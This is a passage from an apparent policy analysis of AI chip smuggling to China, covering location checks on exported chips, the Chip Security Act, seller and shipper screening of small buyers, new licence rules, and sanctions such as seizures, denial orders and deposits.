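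| Random request to return a chip | High | Very good, if BIS knows who owns the chip |
| Signal delay | High | Good once chips are running |
| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Useful only before a sale |
| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Puts pressure on sellers |
| Comparing the stated use with the buyer's business | Low | Could expose a dormant company, but not a well-prepared front |
| Audits of rented computing power | Medium | Little, because it applies to cloud companies |

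Return requests are probably the best fit. BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would check that the chip was genuine and return it. The short deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip from another country in time, and the government wouldn't have to send anyone to the site. An owner who had sold all their chips would fail the first request.

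The method would burden small firms more than large ones. A company with a single eight-chip server would lose an eighth of its computing power while one chip was away, and perhaps all of it while someone removed the chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS lend replacements from a reserve stock. They also suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

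A video walkthrough is even cheaper. An employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor tells them where to go and which server to open. The instructions have to be unpredictable, since AI can now generate convincing video in real time. A well-prepared smuggler might pass, but the owner of a shell company with an empty office would have no servers to show.

Resale is the hardest part for every method. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable when a distributor or reseller resells a chip, unless they knew it was going somewhere forbidden. Foreign resellers remain liable under US law, but investigators may need another government's help to see their records. If nobody records the second sale, BIS will send its return request to someone who no longer has the chip.

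Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central register of chips and their owners that would ideally include sales in third countries. BIS could run it like car registration, holding the last registered owner responsible for a chip until they report selling it. Honest resellers would then have a strong reason to report sales. This responsibility wouldn't deter a shell company, but the register would at least show who had sold it the chips.

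### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill.

The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the method. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the department could accept inspections, statements by companies, or location signals that a chip sends when it comes online. The choice matters for small actors because a signed statement from a shell company would be no evidence of where its chips are. Signals would apply to a chip whoever bought it, and inspections could work if they reached small buyers.

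Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author has no legal background, quotes the committee's text and identifies two weaknesses. The bill mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced, so a fixed annual visit could satisfy it. The deadlines are also long:

| Step | Deadline in the March text | Date if enacted in December 2026 |
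|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism for exported chips | One year | December 2027 |
| Require reports to BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted | One year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms, if the department chooses to | Two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The original bill allowed only 180 days for each of the first two steps. The department could act before these deadlines. The reporting duty directly addresses silent chips, though companies first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The March text also permits, but doesn't require, the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which would be more useful against resale than anything else in the bill.

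The requirement has a serious gap because it covers only chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, not chips sold domestically. Hao Global told Lenovo that its first order was for an American user, so Lenovo would not have had to add any security mechanism. Nvidia could largely close the gap by putting the necessary software on every chip it makes, but the bill doesn't require that. The rule could also leave out chips sold before it takes effect.

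The bill's prospects improved sharply in December 2026. Since the summer, its supporters had been trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, but the technology industry opposed them, as did the White House, Semafor reported in August. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). By 9 December the House's final version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on course to pass the defence bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The final wording may differ from the committee's March text, but that text is a reasonable guide to what the department will have to do.

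### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him during technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

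The basic technique is very likely feasible. Foster is an interested party, but his account is not the only evidence. Nvidia has been developing software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, and it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Other engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Two people told Reuters in 2025 that Alphabet uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft.

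A fairer question is whether the system works reliably on millions of chips. Trade associations want proof at global scale before the rule applies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. That is correct, but the associations are right to worry about false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million chips, BIS would have 10,000 false alerts to deal with. Commerce could start with a few high-risk countries and delay penalties until the error rate is known.

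Checking where chips are would cost little compared with the price of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the software would cost under $1 million and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, while each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Inspections and return requests would cost more per chip, but they only need to cover a sample.

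The industry also worries about security, because any feature that lets a chip communicate with an outside server gives attackers a target. The Action Fund replies that chips already send out data on their temperature and power use, so adding location would change little. A feature that only answers location requests should be fairly safe, since an attacker might learn where a chip was but couldn't switch it off. The objection would be much stronger against a bill Foster plans for 2027, which would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. A fault in that system might shut down lawful data centres.

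Lost sales are the hardest objection to assess. Foreign customers may not want an American company or government to know where their chips are, and some could turn to Chinese suppliers. China's internet regulator has already raised this kind of concern, summoning Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown features in the H20. But buyers who want Blackwell-class chips have few alternatives, and a large data centre's location is rarely secret. Nvidia also earns revenue from chips that are later smuggled, so effective checks could reduce its sales even if no honest customer left. While chips are scarce, though, it could probably sell the same ones to other buyers.

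### Would this deter a small smuggler?

Location checks could help deter small smugglers by exposing them sooner, linking the missing chips to them, and reducing what their customers will pay.

Earlier discovery would reduce a smuggler's earnings even if nobody prosecuted him. The broker who expects $300,000 from five shipments would make only $120,000 if his supplier learned that the first order had never come online and stopped selling to him after the second. His break-even probability would fall from 41 percent to 21 percent, assuming the same fine and prison term. He could try again under a new company name, so the benefit depends on whether suppliers recognise him.

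A register of serial numbers would let investigators start with a missing chip and look up who last owned it. At present they often start with a tip and have to work out which chips a company bought. A register should worry licensed resellers, who can't easily explain why 40 servers sold to one customer have all vanished. The Danish DNA study by Anker and colleagues is the closest evidence that being identifiable deters people, though a smuggler who buys under someone else's name might feel much safer than someone whose DNA was on file.

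The chance of punishment would depend largely on what BIS did with the alerts. The broker's five shipments would become unprofitable on average if the risk per shipment rose from 3 percent to about 10 percent. If location checks flagged 80 percent of diverted orders, investigators would have to catch and punish the person behind roughly one flagged order in eleven to reach that level. That seems achievable for an agency with enough staff, but BIS already has more leads than it can follow. If it ignored the alerts, smugglers would soon learn that nothing happens when a chip doesn't respond to a location check.

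The effect on resale value is the least certain of the three. Chinese buyers break no Chinese law by owning smuggled chips, so being identifiable isn't much of a threat to them in itself. They might pay less if they had to keep the chips off outside networks, couldn't get software updates, or feared that a later update would disable the chips. Foster's licensing plan would reduce the price far more than location checks would, because a chip that won't run without a valid licence is worth very little to a smuggler's customer.

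Even a small discount would sharply reduce a smuggler's profit when the premium is small. If customers paid 10 percent less because the chips were traceable, the smuggler who makes $400,000 on 100 chips at a 20 percent premium would make only $124,000. But if he could sell them for five times the lawful price, as sellers of Blackwell servers have been asking, the same discount would reduce his profit by only about 13 percent. Nvidia's location software will reportedly come first to Blackwell chips, where a lower resale price would deter smugglers least. Most of the deterrence for those chips would have to come from the risk that a chip that isn't reporting its location leads investigators to the person who bought it.

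## Making sellers and shippers screen small buyers

A location check can start only once the buyer has the chips. The companies that sell the hardware, ship it or handle the payment can stop a deal earlier, and most of them have a business to lose. When the smuggler is judgment-proof, the law can use gatekeeper liability, which places a duty on one of these companies and punishes it for neglecting that duty.

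The law professor Reinier Kraakman set out the theory in a 1986 article, *Gatekeepers*. He argued that the approach is worth using if ordinary penalties don't deter wrongdoers and the gatekeepers (here, sellers and shippers) have too little reason of their own to turn them away. Gatekeepers must also be able to stop wrongdoers reliably, even when wrongdoers can look for a less careful gatekeeper, and the law must be able to make gatekeepers do this at a reasonable cost.

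Fines do little to deter small chip smugglers, and a seller earns as much from a smuggler's order as from anyone else's. Suppose a distributor makes 10 percent, or $230,000, on an order of 100 chips. If the chips go to China and BIS proves that the distributor had reason to know they would, the fine could be $4.6 million. If BIS can prove this in one out of ten such cases, the distributor still profits on average from selling to any buyer who is less than 50 percent likely to be a smuggler. If the distributor would also lose the right to sell Nvidia products, worth another $5 million, that threshold drops to 24 percent. Whether sellers can tell which buyers are smugglers is less certain.

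### What sellers must do now

BIS's regulations forbid anyone to sell, finance, store or transport goods if they know that someone has broken the export rules, or is about to, in dealing with those goods. The ban covers freight companies and banks as well as sellers. "Knowledge" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Knowledge in this sense is easier to prove than the wilfulness that a criminal conviction requires.

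The standard still requires little of a seller who notices nothing unusual. Under BIS's long-standing "Know Your Customer" guidance, an exporter can generally believe what a customer says unless there is a red flag, a sign that the goods may be going somewhere forbidden. If there is one, the exporter has to look into it.

On 13 May 2025 BIS published guidance on red flags specific to AI chips. These include a customer who bought no such chips before the October 2022 controls and a data centre that can't confirm it has the power and cooling for the order. BIS also advised sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it. Ignoring this advice isn't an offence in itself, but a seller who missed a published warning sign will find it harder to claim ignorance.

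BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule the same day, which made it unclear whether sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies were allowed, according to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said publicly that Chinese companies had been buying Blackwell chips this way, "very likely at scale". Until it issued guidance in May 2026, BIS was therefore asking sellers to examine their buyers more closely while leaving them unsure which buyers were forbidden. It is now clear that sellers have to find out where a buyer's parent company is headquartered.

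The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on rented computing power, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in China or another embargoed country owns or controls them, even indirectly. Companies that sell only to American buyers aren't exporters, so most of them can still wait for a red flag before investigating a buyer.

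### Sales inside the United States

An exporter normally has to file a report with the US government that describes the goods and gives their value, destination and recipient. A domestic sale produces only an invoice, so smugglers have a good reason to buy the chips in America and do the exporting themselves, and to lie to the seller about the end user, as Alan Hao Hsu did to Lenovo.

Congress could close much of this gap by requiring a short statement from anyone who buys more than, say, eight controlled chips in a year. The buyer would name the end user, give the address where the chips will run, and declare any plan to export them. The seller would keep the statement with the chips' serial numbers and send BIS a copy for first-time buyers. American businesses already file a similar report with the government when they receive more than $10,000 in cash. The requirement would probably need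 a new law, because ECRA mainly covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries.

A smuggler who lied on the form would have signed a false statement to the government, which can be a crime even if the chips never leave the country. The form would also give prosecutors written evidence that he knew the truth mattered. BIS could compare the forms with company records and might notice when a company with no recent business orders millions of dollars of servers.

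### The Earthmade Computer case

In October 2026, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the 38-year-old California technology executive who owns Earthmade Computer, in connection with $300 million of servers. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse him and others of using the company to buy restricted servers in 2023 and 2024. They allegedly sent the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false documents naming end users who could lawfully receive them.

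The indictment alleges that Lui arranged to send one order of 27 servers, costing about $7.6 million, from Los Angeles to Malaysia. It says another member of the alleged scheme later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. It also says that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024.

The Justice Department has not named the company that made the servers, and Earthmade may have had several suppliers who each saw only part of the business. Any of them could have asked where the servers would run. $300 million would buy nearly 1,100 servers at about $280,000 each. If each contained eight H100s, it would use around 10 kilowatts, or about 11 megawatts in total before cooling. Very few data centres large enough to take that order would be unknown to the industry. A supplier could have phoned the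 data centre, using a number it had found itself, and asked for proof that the first batch was running before it shipped the next.

The payments were probably the clearest warning sign, but a supplier wouldn't have seen them, because its money came from Earthmade. Earthmade's bank could see that shipping companies, which customers normally pay to carry goods, were paying about $18 million a month for computers. A freight agent might innocently buy on a customer's behalf, for example, but the payments would have been worth asking about. The freight company could see the route and the declared contents. None of these firms could see everything, which is a reason to give each a duty that fits what it knows.

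It is unclear whether any of them alerted the authorities. When the Justice Department announced the arrest, an FBI official thanked private-sector partners for their help but didn't name them.

### Nvidia's due diligence

Most of the recent criticism of Nvidia concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that was a very large buyer. The dispute is about how much a seller has to find out about its customers, which matters just as much for small buyers. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators told the Commerce Department that Nvidia's due diligence duties "cannot be waived or outsourced". They also cited BIS's warning against "self-blinding", or avoiding bad news about a customer. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Treasury Secretary questions whether Nvidia knowingly sold AI GPUs*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held Nvidia itself responsible and questioned whether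 it had knowingly sold to shell companies.

Nvidia replied that the government had never formally told it to stop. BIS can do this by putting a company on its Entity List or by sending the seller an "is informed" letter, which says that sales to a particular customer need a licence. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that Nvidia blocked Megaspeed voluntarily in June 2025 without either of these. Nvidia did act without an order, but it already knew that the government was interested, because Commerce investigators had asked for its Megaspeed sales records the month before.

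Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent 11 hours in a closed interview with House members on 1 December 2026. According to the Republican majority's summary, he didn't know or couldn't recall what checks Nvidia had done on Megaspeed, or why it had stopped selling to the company. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports the reason he gave the Senate Banking Committee two days later, which was that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections and Nvidia got the impression it wasn't supposed to look in every box. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

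Huang also told the Senate he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He said Nvidia had obeyed the law and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he listed a new chief compliance officer, a vice president for global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

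Nvidia can't vet a reseller's customers itself, as Huang says, but it chooses its direct customers and could require them to screen their own buyers and pass the same condition down the chain. Outsiders have traced some of these sales with far less information about the chips than Nvidia has. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

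Officials also have some responsibility to warn sellers about suspicious customers. Representative Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked why the administration had not shared its concerns about Megaspeed with Nvidia. A seller can refuse a customer on suspicion alone, without the proof a prosecutor needs, so an early warning could stop shipments years before a trial. But it may also alert the customer that he is under investigation.

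### A screening procedure for first-time buyers

In a workable procedure, the seller would ask every first-time small buyer the same questions, starting with the cheapest. The costs below are rough estimates of what a seller would spend per buyer.

| Step | What the seller asks for | Cost | Smugglers it would miss | Honest buyers it would flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Owners and ultimate parent, compared with company registers | $50–500 | Those with a stand-in owner | Firms with many foreign investors |
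| Business history | Incorporation date, accounts and trade references | $50–200 | Established resellers | Start-ups |
| Source of funds | Who is really paying, with bank evidence | $100–500 | Those with a plausible lender | Firms whose customers pay in advance |
| Power | Data centre contract, confirmed by the operator | $200–1,000 | Those who rent real space | Buyers still negotiating a lease |
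| Installation | Proof that a first batch is running before the rest ships | $100–500 | Those who divert only later batches | Data centres running late |
| Resale terms | A promise to name the next buyer and screen him too | Under $100 | Anyone willing to break a contract | Resellers who guard their customer lists |

All six steps would cost about $500 to $2,800. That is at most 0.12 percent of a $2.3 million order, but it could be 1 percent of the price of a single server and perhaps a tenth of the seller's profit on it. For a single-server order, a seller could reasonably stop after the first two steps if nothing looked wrong.

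Checking that a buyer has enough power to run the chips is probably the best value. A hundred H100s need about 130 kilowatts, which an ordinary office can't supply, and if the buyer has a contract with a data centre, the operator can confirm it independently. Smugglers can get around the check by renting space, as the broker known as William did in Malaysia for his customer, but that costs money and creates another witness.

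Proof of installation is more reliable but slower. Huang told the Senate that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before installation, so many honest buyers would miss a short deadline. The seller could ask for a construction schedule at the start and treat only a long, unexplained delay as suspicious.

A buyer's promise about resale is useful even when he has no assets and therefore little to fear from a lawsuit. If he breaks it, the seller has a clear reason to stop supplying him, and prosecutors have evidence that he knew the rules.

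Even accurate screening will flag many honest firms, because smugglers are presumably a small minority of buyers. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 first-time buyers are smugglers, and the ownership and history checks flag 80 percent of smugglers and 5 percent of honest buyers. The seller would flag 16 smugglers and 49 honest firms. If it refused them all, it would turn away about three honest firms for every smuggler. If it instead asked those 65 buyers about money and power, and this second check was equally accurate, it would refuse about 13 smugglers and two honest firms. It would probably refuse more honest firms than that, because an honest start-up flagged by the first checks may also not have a data centre contract yet.

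In this example, sellers stop 64 percent of smugglers, but a smuggler who is refused can try another seller. If he tried five sellers, each with an independent 64 percent chance of stopping him, he would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one that would sell to him. Sellers should therefore report refused orders to BIS, which could warn the others. BIS already has more leads than it can investigate, but a computer could match refused buyers' names against new orders.

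Freight companies need a much shorter list of checks. They can't open every crate or judge a data centre's power supply, and they earn too little per shipment to pay for detailed research. They could compare a shipment's declared contents with its weight and insured value, and refuse to carry AI servers to another freight company unless someone names the final recipient.

### Licences for five more countries

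Until recently, a smuggler who claimed his servers were for a company in Malaysia often needed no licence to export them. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia or Singapore appeared valid when they left the United States, and prosecutors said neither destination required a licence at the time.

Since 19 November 2026, a new Commerce Department rule has required a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the requirement by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule also covers re-exports to these countries and transfers within them, so a reseller in Kuala Lumpur needs a licence to sell chips to another company in the same city. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's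 national security adviser.

This requirement applies whether or not the exporter suspects anything. Anyone attempting a scheme like the one alleged against Lui would now have to submit a licence application, which officials would read before the servers left, or lie about the goods or destination, which customs officers could catch. This is better than relying on each seller to notice a red flag.

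Companies don't need the licence if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. This exclusion makes sense for a large American cloud company with a data centre in Johor, but a smuggler could register a shell company in Texas and have it receive servers in Malaysia. The exclusion will be safe only if the exporter checks that the American parent is a real business and BIS reads the reports.

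Smugglers could also use countries the rule doesn't cover, which include all of Europe. Traders said they had begun moving shipments there about a year before the rule. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. These threats may persuade governments to police their resellers, but they would be hard to carry out against a close ally.

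The details may still change, as Morrison Foerster reports that BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. The firm also reports a 30-day exemption for some shipments that were already on their way.

### The cost to honest buyers and sellers

Screening costs small firms more per chip than large ones, and start-ups fail several checks just by being new. Kovar phoned Earthmade after the arrest and reached a recorded message from a man who gave his name as "Greg". Thousands of honest small businesses have a voicemail like that, though it might look suspicious in hindsight. The fairest remedy is to let a buyer make up for a short history with other evidence, such as a confirmed data centre contract, and then to skip most of the checks on later orders.

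Sellers might also turn away people who seem Chinese. This would be wrong, and refusing a contract because of someone's ancestry can violate a federal civil rights law from 1866. It would also work badly, because two of the three people charged in March 2026 over servers for Thailand were US citizens. The export rules depend on where a company and its owners are based, so an American born in Shenzhen who lives in Houston is not a restricted buyer. Asking everyone the same questions and recording the reason for each refusal would reduce this risk. BIS could review those records for unfair patterns.

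The most serious practical problem may be suppliers who collect documents without verifying them. Lui allegedly had documents naming acceptable end users, and such a supplier could have filed them and kept selling. Checks are much more useful when the information comes from a source other than the buyer, such as a data centre operator or a company register.

Strict sellers may lose customers to lax ones. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary screening but a weaker one against a legal duty, because a duty would apply to all American sellers, though they would still face foreign competition. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) notes that the new licence exclusion could favour American cloud firms over other data centre operators in Thailand. If a Thai company has to wait for a licence and an American rival doesn't, the Thai company has some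 reason to look for another supplier.

### What happened when banks had to screen customers

Banks have been gatekeepers against money laundering for decades. They have to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the new chip rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

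Banks file many reports, but the reports are only partly useful. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of their reports. That figure understates the reports' value, because investigators can search old reports when they start a new case. When the GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, more than 72 percent said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

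A field experiment gives more direct evidence on whether gatekeepers ask the right questions. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients. International standards called for such firms to identify their clients, but nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries, perhaps because they had been under more pressure to do so. So writing a duty into the rules achieves little unless someone tests whether firms carry it out. BIS could run a similar test by sending fictitious small buyers to resellers.

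Banks also responded to the rules by dropping customers. In a GAO survey published in 2018, about 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border said they had closed accounts because of money laundering risk. Some of those customers were surely honest. Chip sellers could easily drop small buyers too, since one large cloud company is worth more to them than a hundred start-ups.

Screening customers is in some ways easier for chip sellers than for banks. A large bank handles millions of payments a day and must rely on automated alerts, while a distributor may see only a few hundred new buyers of AI servers in a year. Each server sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the distributor can afford to have a person review every new buyer. It can also ask to see the buyer's data centre, whereas a bank often has only the customer's explanation of a payment.

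Előd Takáts's 2011 paper on "crying wolf" showed how very high fines for failing to report suspicious transactions can lead banks to report almost everything, which makes the useful reports hard to find. BIS would do better to fine sellers for skipping the required checks than for failing to recognise a smuggler. Sellers who had done the checks would then have no reason to report every start-up they felt unsure about.

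## Fitting sanctions to people and firms with few assets

Some smugglers will get past every check a seller makes. If the buyer is a shell company like Hao Global, BIS can fine it twice the value of the chips but may collect nothing. The government can also seize the goods, bar people from the export trade, imprison them, or deport them if they aren't citizens, and none of these penalties depends on what the offender can pay.

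They vary a lot in speed and in how much the government has to prove. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Sanction | Main legal basis | Speed | What the government must show | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of goods | ECRA | Hours or days | Probable cause to suspect an illegal export | Whoever has paid for them |
| Civil forfeiture of goods | ECRA and older export laws | Months | Usually that a violation is more likely than not | Whoever has paid for them |
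| Forfeiture of proceeds | ECRA | Years | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | The smuggler, if investigators find the money |
| Temporary denial order | BIS regulations | Days or weeks | Reason to believe a violation is imminent | The people and firms it names |
| Entity List | BIS regulations | Months or years | Reasonable cause to believe there is a significant risk | The firm, its staff and its honest customers |
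| Civil penalty on the owner | ECRA | Months or years | That a violation is more likely than not | The owner |
| Prison | ECRA or smuggling law | Years | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | The offender and his family |
| Deportation | Immigration law | Months or years | Clear and convincing evidence | Non-citizens and their families |

### Taking the goods and the money

BIS officers can seize controlled chips before prosecutors charge anyone. To keep the chips, the government can bring a civil case against the goods or wait for an ECRA conviction. *Penalties*, the U.S. Code section that covers punishment under ECRA, requires a convicted exporter to forfeit the goods, any property he used in the crime, and the gross proceeds.

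Gross proceeds can be far larger than profit. A smuggler who sells 100 chips for $2.76 million and makes $400,000 could have to forfeit the full $2.76 million. If he has spent it, a court can usually take other property instead. A minor helper should owe much less. In *Honeycutt v. United States* (2017), a drug case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant forfeits only what he himself obtained, and the same reasoning would probably limit a packer who earned $1,000 to forfeiting that amount.

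A forfeiture order can recover only the assets investigators find, so it helps to freeze assets early. Chua (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that in July 2026, before any trial, Singapore police blocked the sale of a house valued at about S$55 million (US$42 million) and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Days later, Berita Harian's *Jual cip Nvidia* (2026) reported that prosecutors had accused a man of spending more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds on a luxury bungalow. If the charge is true, some people in this trade appear judgment-proof only because nobody has found their money.

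Seizure can also produce evidence, because anyone who wants the goods back has to explain whose they are, under penalty of perjury in a civil forfeiture case. Fox alleged in the affidavit that, after BIS detained the chips from the New Jersey warehouse, Benlin Yuan and others planned a false "compliance back-story" to recover them. Lying to BIS during an investigation itself violates ECRA.

### Barring people from the trade

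A temporary denial order bars the people it names from exporting American goods, and they get no hearing beforehand. *Temporary denials*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires BIS to show that a violation is about to happen or that future ones are likely. Deliberate, hidden violations count as evidence that more are likely, so BIS doesn't need to know when the next shipment will leave. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can ask to renew it.

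A denial order works mostly through other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* makes it a violation for anyone to do what a denial order forbids, so an honest freight company has to refuse a shipment the order covers. The bureau can also extend the order to people and firms connected with the target, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) describes as a way to prevent evasion. Without this power, an owner could get around the order by opening another company. The ten-year export bar that can follow a conviction also extends to related parties.

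Denial orders are weaker against purchases inside the United States, because they cover goods that someone has exported or is going to export. A supplier who believed he was making a domestic sale might not break the order, though a routine search for the buyer's name would reveal the order.

For foreign companies, BIS mainly uses the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send American goods to a listed company, and BIS usually refuses. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides whom to list, and the Treasury sometimes joins them, according to the Federal Register.

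On 23 November 2026 BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) dates the investigation to 2024, though a decision that needs so little proof should be quick. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, enough time for a shell company to open, ship its chips and close several times.

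The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can list addresses as well as companies. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 26 entities and three addresses. Listing an address stops a smuggler from reusing the same office under a new company name, but it can also hurt honest firms in the building.

In September 2025 BIS also extended its listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but two months later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026. Even in force, an ownership rule would not cover companies that a smuggler registers under different friends' names.

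### Reaching the owner

BIS can charge the owner of a shell company personally with causing or aiding the violation, without having to persuade a court to look behind the company. If he can't pay the whole fine, BIS can suspend part of it during a probation period and collect that part if he breaks the conditions. For a careless reseller, a suspended $200,000 fine may be better than an immediate one that closes his business. A suspended fine would matter much less to someone who had already moved his money abroad.

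The government can also use immigration law against non-citizens. It can seek to deport those who have violated or evaded export law, even if they haven't been convicted of a crime. Consular officers can refuse a visa to anyone they reasonably believe is coming to the United States to violate those laws.

Deportation works poorly against organisers, because a broker sent back to China can keep working from there and is no longer available to testify. It is much harsher on helpers whose lives are in America, some of whom are useful witnesses. One witness against Yuan is an employee of his company who was seeking permanent residence and had removed Nvidia labels from chips. People in that position may stay silent if talking could get them deported. The United States can grant up to 200 visas a year to people who help with criminal cases, and prosecutors could offer some of these in chip cases.

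### Who loses a prepaid shipment

Suppose a broker buys 100 chips for $2.3 million, spends $60,000 on other costs, and sells them to a customer in China for $2.76 million. If agents seize the chips before delivery, the broker's loss depends on who paid for them.

| Payment | Broker's result if the chips arrive | Broker's result if agents seize them | Buyer's loss if agents seize them |
|---|---|---|---|
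| Buyer pays everything in advance | $400,000 profit | $400,000 profit | $2.76 million |
| Buyer pays half in advance | $400,000 profit | $980,000 loss | $1.38 million |
| Buyer pays on delivery | $400,000 profit | $2.36 million loss | None |

The first row assumes that the broker gives no refund and that agents don't find his money. In the New Jersey case, the buyers' side offered $1 million to recover the chips, which suggests that the buyers stood to bear the loss. Buyers who lose shipments may insist on paying less in advance, which would put more of the broker's own money at risk. But seizures are probably too rare to change how most buyers pay.

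A compulsory deposit would put a reseller's own money at risk from the start. A distributor could take a deposit from every new reseller and return it once the chips were running at the declared address. The reseller could instead provide a bond from a surety, a company that pays if the reseller doesn't. The distributor could keep the deposit without proof of a crime if the reseller failed to show where the chips were.

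For a broker who makes $400,000 on a prepaid shipment, the deposit needed to remove his expected profit is:

deposit = $400,000 / chance of losing it

If a smuggler has a 5 percent chance of losing his deposit, the deposit would have to be $8 million to deter him, more than three times the price of the chips. If location checks raised that chance to 80 percent, a deposit of $500,000 would be enough, or about 22 percent of the price. Deposits and location checks therefore deter smuggling much better together than either does alone.

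Deposits would do little to stop Blackwell smuggling. Deterring someone from smuggling a server that costs $600,000 in the United States and sells for five times as much in China would take a deposit of about $3 million, even if the smuggler had an 80 percent chance of losing it. The Chinese buyer could also lend the broker the deposit, and would then again bear the loss.

Bonds could be expensive for honest resellers. A surety might charge an established firm 3 percent a year, or $15,000 on a $500,000 bond, but require a start-up to hand over the whole $500,000 as security. But sureties have a reason to investigate their clients, and they usually make owners personally promise to repay any loss, so a bond can make an owner pay even if the company has no assets.

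Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has required $50,000 bonds from many medical equipment suppliers since 2009, partly to keep out fraudulent firms. In 2013 the health department's inspector general reported that Medicare had barely used the bonds to recover money. A chip bond would deter nobody if neither distributors nor BIS ever claimed on it.

### A few long sentences or many quick sanctions

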